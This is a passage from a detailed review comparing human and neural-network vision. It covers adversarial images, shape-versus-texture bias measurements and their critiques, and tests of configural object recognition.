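In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments, with 1,800 people in all, to test whether people could work out a network's mistaken label. Several used "fooling images", patterns that depict nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as an object. When people had to choose between the network's label and a random one for each of 48 patterns, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they could choose from all 48 labels, the network's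 label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with 10.4% expected by chance.

The results were similar for photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner, which could make a network call a daisy a jaguar. For all 22 of these photographs, people preferred the network's label to a random one.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed this interpretation. They found that people's agreement with networks was weak and varied widely between people and images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, made easier by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled the choice of images, the possible answers and the method of attack in five experiments of their own, agreement fell almost to chance.

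Even if Zhou and Firestone are right, their experiments measure whether people notice a resemblance more than whether they mistake one object for another. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, which people do without believing that the cloud is a dog. Similarly, a person who can guess that a machine labeled a picture "jaguar" may still be sure that it shows a daisy. The study weakens the idea that networks respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, but it doesn't show that these patterns mislead people.

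### Larger changes that do alter what people see

Most of the attacks described so far came from ordinarily trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared such attacks with ones computed on adversarially trained networks. They showed the altered pictures for 200 milliseconds to 119 people, who chose among nine animal categories. They measured each change by its Euclidean distance from the original and focused on distances up to 30. Random changes in this range do not change people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

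Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. But when the attacked network was adversarially trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of human answers at distance 30 no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, up to the same distance, had no such effect.

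These changes are well beyond the usual budget. Moving all 150,528 values of a picture by 4/255 gives a distance of about 6, whereas a distance of 30, spread evenly, moves each value by about 20/255. At a distance of about 9, people began to choose the target category more than 10% of the time. Changes had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people's answers as much as they disrupted those of a second network of the same robust type.

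Whether the people were wrong is debatable. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled their participants, because viewers with unlimited time generally still gave the original answer. But in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. If the attack has drawn a recognisable bird over a dog, "bird" may be a fair description of the new picture. A machine with the same perception as humans would then also change its answer, and would score badly on any test that counted only the original label as correct for changes of that size.

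According to Gaziv and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that individual sites in monkey visual cortex were about as sensitive to adversarial attack as individual units in the corresponding layer of adversarially trained networks. The networks also predicted very small image changes to which the neural sites were unexpectedly sensitive. If single sites are this sensitive, the stability of an animal's final decision may depend on how the brain combines their signals.

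Another team, whose work Veerabadran and colleagues summarise, fitted a network to face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter images towards a chosen category. Both monkeys and people responded as the network predicted, although the changes to the images were not subtle.

### Robust networks that still disagree with people

The results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives networks some features that people share. But a network with these features can still categorize images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), using images on which robust networks disagree.

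They took four classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255 and, for each pair, searched for images that the two confidently put in different classes. A separate network trained to generate ImageNet-like pictures produced the candidates, so the images kept some natural structure. The search used no gradients, so unreliable gradients could not distort it. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 of these images, with ten judgements per image.

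Each of the four classifiers predicted individual human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other people predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because the two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. Their results show only that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

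A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not involved in making the images. Their agreement with people averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% between one person and another. The images are still unusual, since they were chosen because robust networks classify them differently. But the gap shows that a network can resist small changes without acquiring human categories, so the success of adversarial training is not evidence that human-like recognition produces robustness.

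People do not always agree on what an image shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* presents a 2025 dataset of digit images that lie near the boundaries between a network's classes and that people label differently. It draws on 116,715 responses from 246 people and excludes 154 others who did poorly on check questions. Because people's answers vary, a robust classifier has no single label to preserve for such images.

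### Scrambled and degraded pictures

Researchers can compare people and networks directly on unfamiliar images. The scrambling experiment by Malik and colleagues includes several conditions relevant to the role of contours. In some, a program divided each picture into irregular regions of similar colour, which tend to follow the edges of objects, and shuffled the pixels inside each region. In others, it also moved the shuffled pixels to different regions.

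| Change to the picture | People, accuracy | ResNet-50, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86.2% |
| Half the pixels shuffled across the whole picture | 100% | 83.9% |
| All pixels shuffled across the whole picture | 12.8% | 47.5% |
| Half the pixels shuffled within 8, 16 or 64 regions | 65.9%, 96.4%, 99.0% | 71.2%, 73.0%, 75.5% |
| All pixels shuffled within 8, 16 or 64 regions | 52.6%, 74.2%, 33.7% | 51.9%, 58.0%, 67.9% |
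| Pixels shuffled and moved between 8, 16 or 64 regions | 22.0%, 20.7%, 26.1% | 43.0%, 45.5%, 53.7% |

People did very well when half the pixels stayed in place, and poorly when the regions were moved from their original positions. Malik and colleagues conclude that people recognise objects by their contours, while networks use colour and texture. The results are compatible with this conclusion, but shuffling pixels inside a region preserves its average colour and position as well as its outline, so a person could do well by using any of these.

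The human figures are also easily skewed, because everyone saw the same three pictures in each condition, whereas the network figures in the table come from a test set of 3,925. When Malik and colleagues shuffled half the pixels within square blocks, human accuracy was 87% with 20-pixel-wide blocks, 100% with 40-pixel blocks, 47% with 80-pixel blocks and 99% with 160-pixel blocks. Nothing about the scrambling explains a drop at 80 pixels alone, and the most likely reason is that one or two of the three pictures in that condition were hard. Hard pictures may also explain the drop to 33.7% in the table.

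People also outperform networks on degraded pictures less consistently than the argument assumes. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the gap has narrowed as networks and their training sets have grown, and that networks now surpass people on some kinds of image noise, though people and networks still make different errors. The results for fully shuffled pictures fit this, although the networks had far more practice with them than the people did.

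### Explanations that do not involve holistic recognition

People resist the faint attacks that fool ordinary networks, but several differences between human vision and a standard network could produce that resistance without holistic recognition.

The retina's resolution is high in roughly the central five degrees of vision and falls off towards the edge, so the eye may not pick up fine detail that an attacker adds away from the centre of gaze. Zhou and Firestone argue that the eye's limits may explain why people can't see the faintest attacks. Some of these are smaller than one step of pixel brightness, so a monitor cannot display them. In such cases, human resistance provides no evidence about how people recognise objects.

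Elsayed and colleagues offer a small piece of evidence for this explanation. They altered one cat picture to look like a dog, and found the result less dog-like when they designed the attack without the retinal layer. This was an informal demonstration on a picture that already resembled a dog, but it suggests that some attacks fail on people because they use the limited change they can make on detail the eye discards.

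The eye cannot fully explain human resistance, because people's choices shifted slightly even when pixel values changed by at most 2 out of 255. Veerabadran and colleagues also cite a brain-imaging study that found different responses in early visual cortex to adversarial changes and to Gaussian noise, so at least part of the adversarial signal gets past the eye. Retinal blur does not automatically protect a machine either. Elsayed and colleagues could compute gradients through their retinal layer, which helped them design a better attack.

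Most image classifiers pass information in one direction, from pixels to label. The visual cortex also has extensive backward and sideways connections, which could let an early guess about the object suppress detail that does not fit. In sparse coding, a related idea, a few active units represent an image and compete with one another, so a faint pattern that matches none of them well may have little effect. Kim and colleagues proposed in 2020 that sparse coding with feedback accounts for human immunity to these errors. As Veerabadran and colleagues describe the argument, the visual pathway filters out the adversarial signal.

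People make fewer errors when they have more time, which is consistent with feedback helping them, since feedback takes time. But Elsayed and colleagues give two possible explanations. Feedback may make people more robust, or people may still be vulnerable to attacks that can't be found using one-way networks, which have no feedback to attack.

Gaziv and colleagues found that viewing time made little difference, but this does not settle the matter. They showed no masking pattern after the picture, so people's brains could keep processing it after it disappeared.

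Veerabadran and colleagues cite several studies in which sideways or backward connections made artificial neural networks more robust. Such gains are convincing only if they persist under an adaptive attack.

**Neural noise.** Neurons respond a little differently each time the same picture appears. If a system's decisions have to tolerate this variation, a much smaller change may rarely alter them. VOneResNet50, a network built on this idea, begins with fixed filters based on a model of primary visual cortex, and their responses vary randomly. Malik and colleagues included it in their scrambling experiment because its designers claimed that it resists attack better than an ordinary network.

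The model with a brain-like front end did worse than ResNet-50 on intact pictures, at 72.2%, and scored below 5% on every test with pixels shuffled within regions, where people reached 99%. Guessing among ten classes gives about 10%, so the scores below 5% suggest that training failed in those conditions and are weak evidence against brain-like front ends. The experiment also included no attacks, so it did not test the claim about them.

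Researchers don't have access to the human brain's gradients, so they can only test people with attacks developed on networks. Most reported failures of networks come from white-box attacks, which use the target network's own gradients. Comparing the two directly therefore exaggerates human resistance.

Veerabadran and colleagues made a fairer comparison, because they tested their attack on people and on a network, and had designed it for neither. The network followed the attack 85.3% of the time and people followed it 52% of the time. So the lack of gradients does not explain the whole difference, although the network was more like the source networks than a brain is. Gaziv and colleagues went from having almost no effect on people to disrupting 90% of people's answers by changing only the network on which they computed the attack. A better model of human vision might lead to smaller changes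 that people would follow, though nobody knows how small they could be.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such changes. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier of high-dimensional inputs that makes some errors under ordinary noise must also have adversarial examples nearby. People do make errors under such noise, but the argument does not imply that human adversarial examples fall within 4/255 or that they are the same ones that fool networks.

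People may resist these errors partly because they learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes and use their vision for many purposes besides naming things. Veerabadran and colleagues cite studies in which networks became more robust when they trained on more images, learned several tasks at once, or represented depth and separated objects from their backgrounds. Some of these changes may encourage a network to treat an object as a unit, but more data and more tasks could improve robustness without having that effect.

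### Isolating the role of holistic recognition

To show that holistic recognition causes resistance, an experiment would have to vary how much people can use the arrangement of an object's parts while keeping the rest of their vision the same. The same people could see attacked pictures in two forms, one with the arrangement intact and one where it doesn't help. They would need enough practice to name the clean pictures equally well in both forms. Their eyes, neural noise and feedback connections would be the same for both, as would the attacker's ignorance of their brains. If holistic recognition protects people, the attack should change more of their answers when the arrangement doesn't help.

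The attacker would have to compute a fresh attack for each form. Otherwise, rearranging the picture would also break up the attack, and people might look more resistant for that reason alone. The two forms should also appear under the same conditions. *LAION-C* (2025) did this in its laboratory study by fixing the lighting and viewing distance and giving its 19 participants 2.5 seconds per picture. People should also be able to say that they don't know, because a forced choice can make a lucky guess look like recognition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) includes a "Cannot tell" button in its test interface.

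A matching experiment on machines would run adaptive attacks on two networks with the same training photographs, the same early layers and similar accuracy. Only one of the networks would be able to use the arrangement of parts.

None of the studies described above both attacked pictures and varied whether people could use the arrangement. Malik and colleagues changed the structure of pictures, while Elsayed, Veerabadran, Gaziv and their colleagues attacked pictures.

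Veerabadran and colleagues also compared attacks from two networks of nearly equal accuracy, one convolutional and one based on self-attention, which lets every patch of a picture influence every other. The self-attention network relied somewhat more on shape. Its shape bias, the share of answers that follow shape when an image combines one object's shape with another's texture, was 46.9%, against 41.7% for the convolutional network. When 396 people saw attacks from both networks side by side at 16/255, they more often judged that the self-attention network's version looked more like the target class.

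That network's changes tended to follow edges in the photograph, and people's preferences rose with the strength of those edges. The correlation was weak (0.16), and the networks differed in other ways. But if people do rely on contours, this would help them resist attacks that leave edges alone and make them more susceptible to attacks that alter edges.

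## Shape bias and how it is measured

The best-known evidence that people recognise objects by shape and networks by finer detail comes from shape-bias scores, like those of the two networks that Veerabadran and colleagues compared. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test that produces these scores. Researchers still use the test widely, but some have recently disputed what its pictures contain and what its score measures.

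### Shape, texture and a conflict between them

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's shape as the contours that describe its three-dimensional form, including those inside the outline. The outline alone is the silhouette. A texture is a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so any piece of it looks much like any other. Elephant skin fits this definition, and so does a photograph packed with bottles, even though each bottle has its own shape. This detail became important in the later dispute.

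Small patches of a photograph contain much of the information that a network needs to classify ImageNet. Each unit of BagNet, a modified ResNet-50, receives only a small square of the picture, so the network cannot relate distant parts of an object. With squares 9 pixels wide, the right class was among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This result cast doubt on the assumption, held by many researchers before 2018, that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

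Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing texture. Networks recognised black silhouettes and edge drawings much less often than people did, but the networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style might have caused the failures. The cue-conflict test is meant to avoid that problem by using pictures that are closer to photographs, in which the shape of one object has the texture of another.

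To build the test, Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 texture pictures, three per class. They kept only pictures that four standard networks all classified correctly. They then used style transfer to combine the photographs with the texture pictures, producing images such as a cat with elephant skin. Style transfer adjusts an image until its features in a neural network match the photograph's at each position, while the overall statistics of those features match the texture picture's. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape class and texture class, or 1,280 in all. Shape and texture conflict in 1,200 of these and belong to the same class in the other 80.

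Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is then

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape class and N_texture those that match the texture class. Any other answer drops out of the calculation.

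People had a shape bias of 95.9%. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet scored far lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network's shape bias depends on its training data as well as its design. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel squares could not adapt in the same way. It had the right class among its top five guesses for only 10.0% of the repainted pictures, which suggests that the repainting had removed most of the useful local patterns. These results do not show whether such training also reduces errors on unfamiliar images.

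### Scores since 2018

Many later image classifiers are vision transformers, which use self-attention between patches of the picture. Early studies found them more shape-biased than convolutional networks, but the design matters less than those studies suggested. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 30% for CMT-B, a transformer with some convolutional layers, and 50% for InceptionV3, an older convolutional network, both trained on ImageNet.

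Networks trained on larger and more varied datasets tend to have higher shape-bias scores, as do networks trained with language. The widely used ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with their captions, scores about 60%. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that ordinary image networks mostly followed texture on a smaller cue-conflict set, while networks trained with language guidance relied more on shape.

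Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested a range of them from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8% when the models chose from a list of classes. Changing only the prompt moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. The image network had evidently passed on information about both shape and texture, and the language model determined which one the answer was based on.

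Generative models have the highest shape bias scores. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes them as much more biased towards shape than traditional convolutional networks. Imagen, a Google program that makes pictures from text, can also classify a picture by checking which class name best helps it remove noise from that picture. Its shape bias was 99%, slightly higher than that of people. Some researchers took this as a hint that human vision also relies on an internal model of how images are formed.

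*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation: Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which erases fine texture. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the test pictures to the same size for OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, an openly available relative of CLIP, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. With a moderate blur instead, it reached 96%, the same as people.

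| Classifier | Shape bias | Measurement reported by |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CMT-B, trained on ImageNet | 30% | Kim and colleagues |
| Vision-language models of 2023–24 | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 60% | Wolff and colleagues |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | Wolff and colleagues |
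| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, test pictures blurred | 96% | Wolff and colleagues |
| Imagen, used as a classifier | 99% | Wolff and colleagues |

Blurring changed none of OpenCLIP's weights, so the network learned nothing new about shape. With blurring, an ordinary ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80%, about what Geirhos and colleagues got by retraining a ResNet-50 on repainted pictures. Blur also made most networks' errors more like people's, up to a point. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to the human eye and the first stages of visual processing, which pass on mainly coarse detail when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. If they are right, part of the original gap between people and networks came from the detail each received rather than how they used it.

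The blur lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy on a wider set of distorted and restyled pictures from 78% to 72%, which is also the human average on that set.

### The flaw in the ratio

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often a classifier recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One names the shape class for 8% of the images and the texture class for 2%. The other manages 80% and 20%. Their scores are

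8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8 and 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8.

On the 1,200 conflict images, the first model would identify the shape in 96 and the second in 960. The first would also give 1,080 irrelevant answers, which would not affect its score.

The ratio can also rise while shape recognition gets worse. Suppose a network names the shape class for 20% of the images and the texture class for 60%, which gives a ratio of 25%. If retraining reduces these figures to 15% and 5%, the ratio rises to 75% even though the network recognises fewer shapes. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that any model could reach 100% by mislabelling every image it would otherwise assign to the texture class. They therefore report accuracy alongside the ratio.

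Networks often have low accuracy on these images. Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained convolutional networks answer with any label they had learned. On average, the networks named the shape class for 4% of the images and the texture class for 21%, so about three answers in four matched neither. When the networks could choose only among the test's classes, as is usual, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. Restricting the choice can replace a wrong answer with one that seems meaningful. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes the network appear to have recognised a cat.

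Papers also differ in how they average shape-bias scores. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but usually reports the median of the per-class scores, so a difference of a few points between two papers may mean little.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the pictures as well as the score. Style transfer carries over colour and small contours along with texture, so a network that chooses the "texture" class may be responding to any of them. The added texture also fills the background, so the texture class takes up more of the picture than the shape class. People answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

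Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 classes. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid of blocks, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffled the blocks. A six-by-six grid, with blocks about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, meaning the contours of individual parts. To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but mostly preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the pictures to grey.

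Twenty people viewed the pictures for the same brief time as in the original test. They chose from written class names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the intact ones.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
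| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture, but almost three quarters when they disrupted local shape. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning contours that fit inside a small area, such as a beak, a wheel or the curve of a handle. Shuffling large blocks of an image leaves many of these parts intact, while shuffling small blocks cuts through them. If so, networks in the cue-conflict test may have been responding to fragments of contour that style transfer had copied along with the texture.

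The two versions of ResNet-50 in the table differ only in training, yet one retains 28% of its accuracy and the other 62%, so this weakness, too, comes largely from training. But modern training did not help every design equally, since EfficientNet retained only 24%. Malik and colleagues had found that a ResNet-50 could do equally well with blocks of any size, but they had trained it on shuffled pictures, whereas the networks here were only tested on them.

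The table's comparison between shape and texture is uneven because the alterations removed more shape than texture. Using standard measures of image detail, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network that loses a fifth of its accuracy when half the texture disappears might lose much more if all of it did. The small-block shuffle also destroys the overall arrangement and creates false edges where blocks meet, so part of the accuracy loss may be unrelated to local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove one cue completely without affecting the others.

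They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Such pictures probably show the object clearly and contain several good cues, so losing one cue would matter less, both for classifiers and for people. Human accuracy hardly changed when the large blocks were out of order, so people did not need the correct arrangement to tell these 16 classes apart. This is some evidence against the claim that people recognise objects as wholes, although harder pictures or more similar classes might give a different result.

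### Showing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built REFINED-BIAS to replace the cue-conflict test. Each of its pictures presents either shape or texture, with as little as possible of the other cue. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. They collected 300 photographs for each class.

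To make a shape picture, a program separated the object from its background, blurred the object's surface and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture picture, it cut patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranged them. The researchers then inspected the pictures by hand and discarded those that didn't show the intended cue clearly.

Sixty-six people were tested on the REFINED-BIAS images and 22 on the older cue-conflict images. On REFINED-BIAS, people correctly named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. On the older images, they had to name both classes, and got 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures right. Participants also agreed less with one another about the older textures. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.29 for the older textures and 0.80 for the new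 ones.

The human score of 96% may partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognise. If people named whichever cue they could recognise, recognition rates of 78% and 42% would alone produce a shape bias of roughly 78 / (78 + 42), or 65%. This calculation is rough because the two groups of people had different tasks.

For networks, Kim and colleagues replaced the ratio with two separate scores. A network ranks all the labels it knows, and each picture earns 1/r points, where r is the rank of the correct label. First place earns 1 point, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. Over N shape pictures the average is

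shape sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/rᵢ,

and texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture pictures. A network that recognises both cues gets two high scores, and one that recognises neither gets two low ones.

BagNet is a useful check because it uses only tiny patches of an image. With 9-pixel squares, it scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected. Kim and colleagues also compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training. Four of them show how much the old and new measures can differ.

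| Training of the ResNet-50 | Old shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern, with blended and altered pictures | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and repainted ImageNet pictures | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget of 5 | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The ordinary network strongly favours texture by the old score, but its new shape and texture scores are almost equal. Modern training made the network much better at recognising shapes, but the old score did not rise, probably because the network also got better at recognising textures.

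Adversarial training produces the opposite mismatch, raising the old score while lowering sensitivity to shape. Training against attacks with a Euclidean budget of 5 more than tripled the old score, but the network became less sensitive to both shape and texture. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, that budget changes each value by about 3 of its 255 steps, which is close to the usual limit. Nine of the 12 adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to shape than the ordinary one, although their old scores were significantly higher as a group. A high shape bias in a robust network is therefore weak evidence that it resists attack by using shape.

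REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. Its white lines on black look very different from the photographs that the networks trained on, a problem that Geirhos and colleagues had adopted style transfer partly to avoid. Kim and colleagues reply that their classes are distinctive enough to overcome it, because ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named 46% of the shapes correctly. But adversarial training might make a network worse at recognizing thin lines without making it less sensitive to shape in photographs.

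The two sensitivities are also measured on different objects, hourglasses for one and strawberries for the other, so comparing them partly means comparing classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with less distinctive classes, training methods intended to encourage the use of shape no longer had a significant effect. They justify the new test partly by its agreement with what they expected each method to do, including their assumption that adversarial training should favour neither cue.

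### What remains of the texture-bias claim

Geirhos and colleagues found that when style transfer gives a cat the skin of an elephant, people mostly answer "cat", while the networks of 2018 mostly labelled the image "elephant". Nobody disputes this result, and their claim that the networks' preference for texture depends on the training data has also held up. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on everyday pictures, satellite photographs and medical scans. The satellite networks' performance fell most when texture was removed, and the medical networks depended more on colour.

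The dispute is largely about what to call the patterns that networks use. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global shape, and their definition of texture includes small repeated shapes, like the bottles. They could therefore count much of what Burgert and colleagues call local shape as texture. That defence is weaker for a single beak or wheel, which is not a texture under either definition. But both groups found that ordinary ImageNet training produces networks that depend heavily on features that fit inside a small region of the image.

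Geirhos and colleagues had also run control experiments that answer some of the later objections. In one, they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white. People still favoured shape. The networks' preference for texture was weaker, which suggests that texture in the background had raised it in the main test. In another, they told people to ignore shape and answer by texture, but people still gave the shape answer about 70% of the time. The silhouette icons alone are unlikely to explain such a strong tendency, though people may have found the textures too hard to identify.

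A conflict test shows which cue a classifier follows when two cues disagree, while a suppression test shows which cue it needs. A network could therefore depend mainly on local shape in ordinary photographs and still classify an image as an elephant when elephant-skin texture covers the whole picture.

Only a narrower version of the holistic argument survives, which is that many networks, especially older ones, rely on small regions more than people do. This is different from being sensitive to tiny changes in pixel values. A high shape bias also doesn't establish holistic recognition, because a network that detected only the outline of one pointed ear could answer "cat" and count as using shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) found only a moderate correlation (0.64) between shape bias and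 its Configural Shape Score, which measures whether a network can recognise objects from the arrangement of their pieces.

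## Holistic recognition: the arrangement of parts versus local detail

"Holistic" can describe at least three different abilities. The first is using a large area of the picture. A classifier that compares the brightness of the left and right halves does this, even though it detects no objects. The second is using an object's outline, which a network might detect as separate stretches of contour without representing how they join. The third is using relations between parts, such as two eyes above a nose. Psychologists call this configural processing, and it is closest to what proponents of holistic recognition mean by taking in features as a whole.

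Psychologists who study faces distinguish three levels of configural processing, according to *Does Holistic Processing Require a Large Brain?*, a study of honeybees and wasps. First-order relations are the basic layout that makes something a face, with the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth. Holistic processing, in a narrower sense of the term, binds the features into a single whole. Second-order relations are slight differences in the distances between features. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) point out in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition* that people are very sensitive to these distances. For example, a person can tell apart two faces with identical features if the eyes are slightly further apart in one.

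Psychologists usually contrast configural processing, which is recognition from the arrangement of parts, with featural processing, which is recognition from the parts themselves. The phrase "holistic, feature-based recognition" therefore combines two abilities, and a system could have one without the other. One system could detect beaks and wheels without using their positions, while another could learn an arrangement without depending on which parts fill it. The two systems would be robust to different changes in an image.

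### Recognition without arrangement

BagNet, the modified ResNet-50 that receives only small squares of a picture, has the first of these profiles by design. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built it so that people could trace each decision to particular patches. The network computes a score e for every class from each patch separately, then averages over all N patches:

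score for class c = (1/N) · Σ e_c(patch i).

BagNet averages the evidence from each patch of an image, so the positions of the patches have no effect. One patch also can't change how much evidence another provides. Brendel and Bethge remark that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give BagNet more evidence for "bike" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

With 17-pixel squares, BagNet's top five guesses included the right class for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as good as AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images. With 33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. The patches that contributed the most evidence included many things a person could name, such as beaks for flamingos and lettering for book jackets. For the tench, a large fish, they showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. BagNet ignores how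 the patches are arranged, whether the feature is a reasonable one like a beak or a poor one like fingers. A classifier can therefore use human-like features without configural recognition.

Brendel and Bethge also tested how closely ordinary networks resemble a bag of patches. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps local patterns but destroys the overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder. But the algorithm matches statistics inside a network and doesn't work for ResNets, so the result may not extend far beyond VGG. In another test, which does allow comparison between designs, they blanked out separate patches one at a time, then all together. For a bag of patches, the separate effects add up exactly to the joint effect. VGG-16 came close to this for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and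 more accurate networks departed from it further. So even in 2019, better networks were combining distant parts in ways that BagNet cannot.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used black silhouettes of animals to remove texture as a cue. They also made a second version of each silhouette that disrupted its configuration but preserved its local features. According to Doshi and colleagues, Baker and Elder cut the silhouette in two across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. People had trouble recognising these "Frankensteins", as Baker and Elder called them, but the networks did not.

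A silhouette has little besides its outline, so the networks must have recognised the animals from pieces of contour, without using the arrangement of the whole shape. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had similarly found, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, that networks could encode short edges and the relations between neighbouring edges but showed no sensitivity to how these fit together as a whole.

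Doshi and colleagues point out that the Frankenstein test has weaknesses, since flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing and a plain silhouette can hide subtle differences in configuration. The result is also awkward for the holistic argument, because the networks were more robust than people on this test. Sensitivity to configuration can reduce accuracy when the configuration changes. A person who relies on the arrangement of a bear's body makes more mistakes when the arrangement is wrong, while a network that relies on the contour of a paw does not.

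### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network can pass only by using the arrangement of parts, whereas it can pass the Frankenstein test by ignoring arrangement. Each item is a pair of pictures made of the same 16 square tiles in a four-by-four grid. For example, the tiles show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The pairs were made by adapting a technique for producing visual anagrams with an image generator, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the program estimates which noise to remove to make the picture look more like the first animal. It then rearranges the tiles, makes the same estimate for the second animal, returns that estimate to the original tile order and combines the two estimates. After many steps, the same tiles form either animal, depending on their arrangement. Every picture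 is in the same black paint style on a grey background, so colour and texture provide little information about which animal it shows.

There are nine possible animals and 72 pairs. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. With N pairs, the Configural Shape Score (CSS) is

CSS = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x₁) = y₁ and f(x₂) = y₂],

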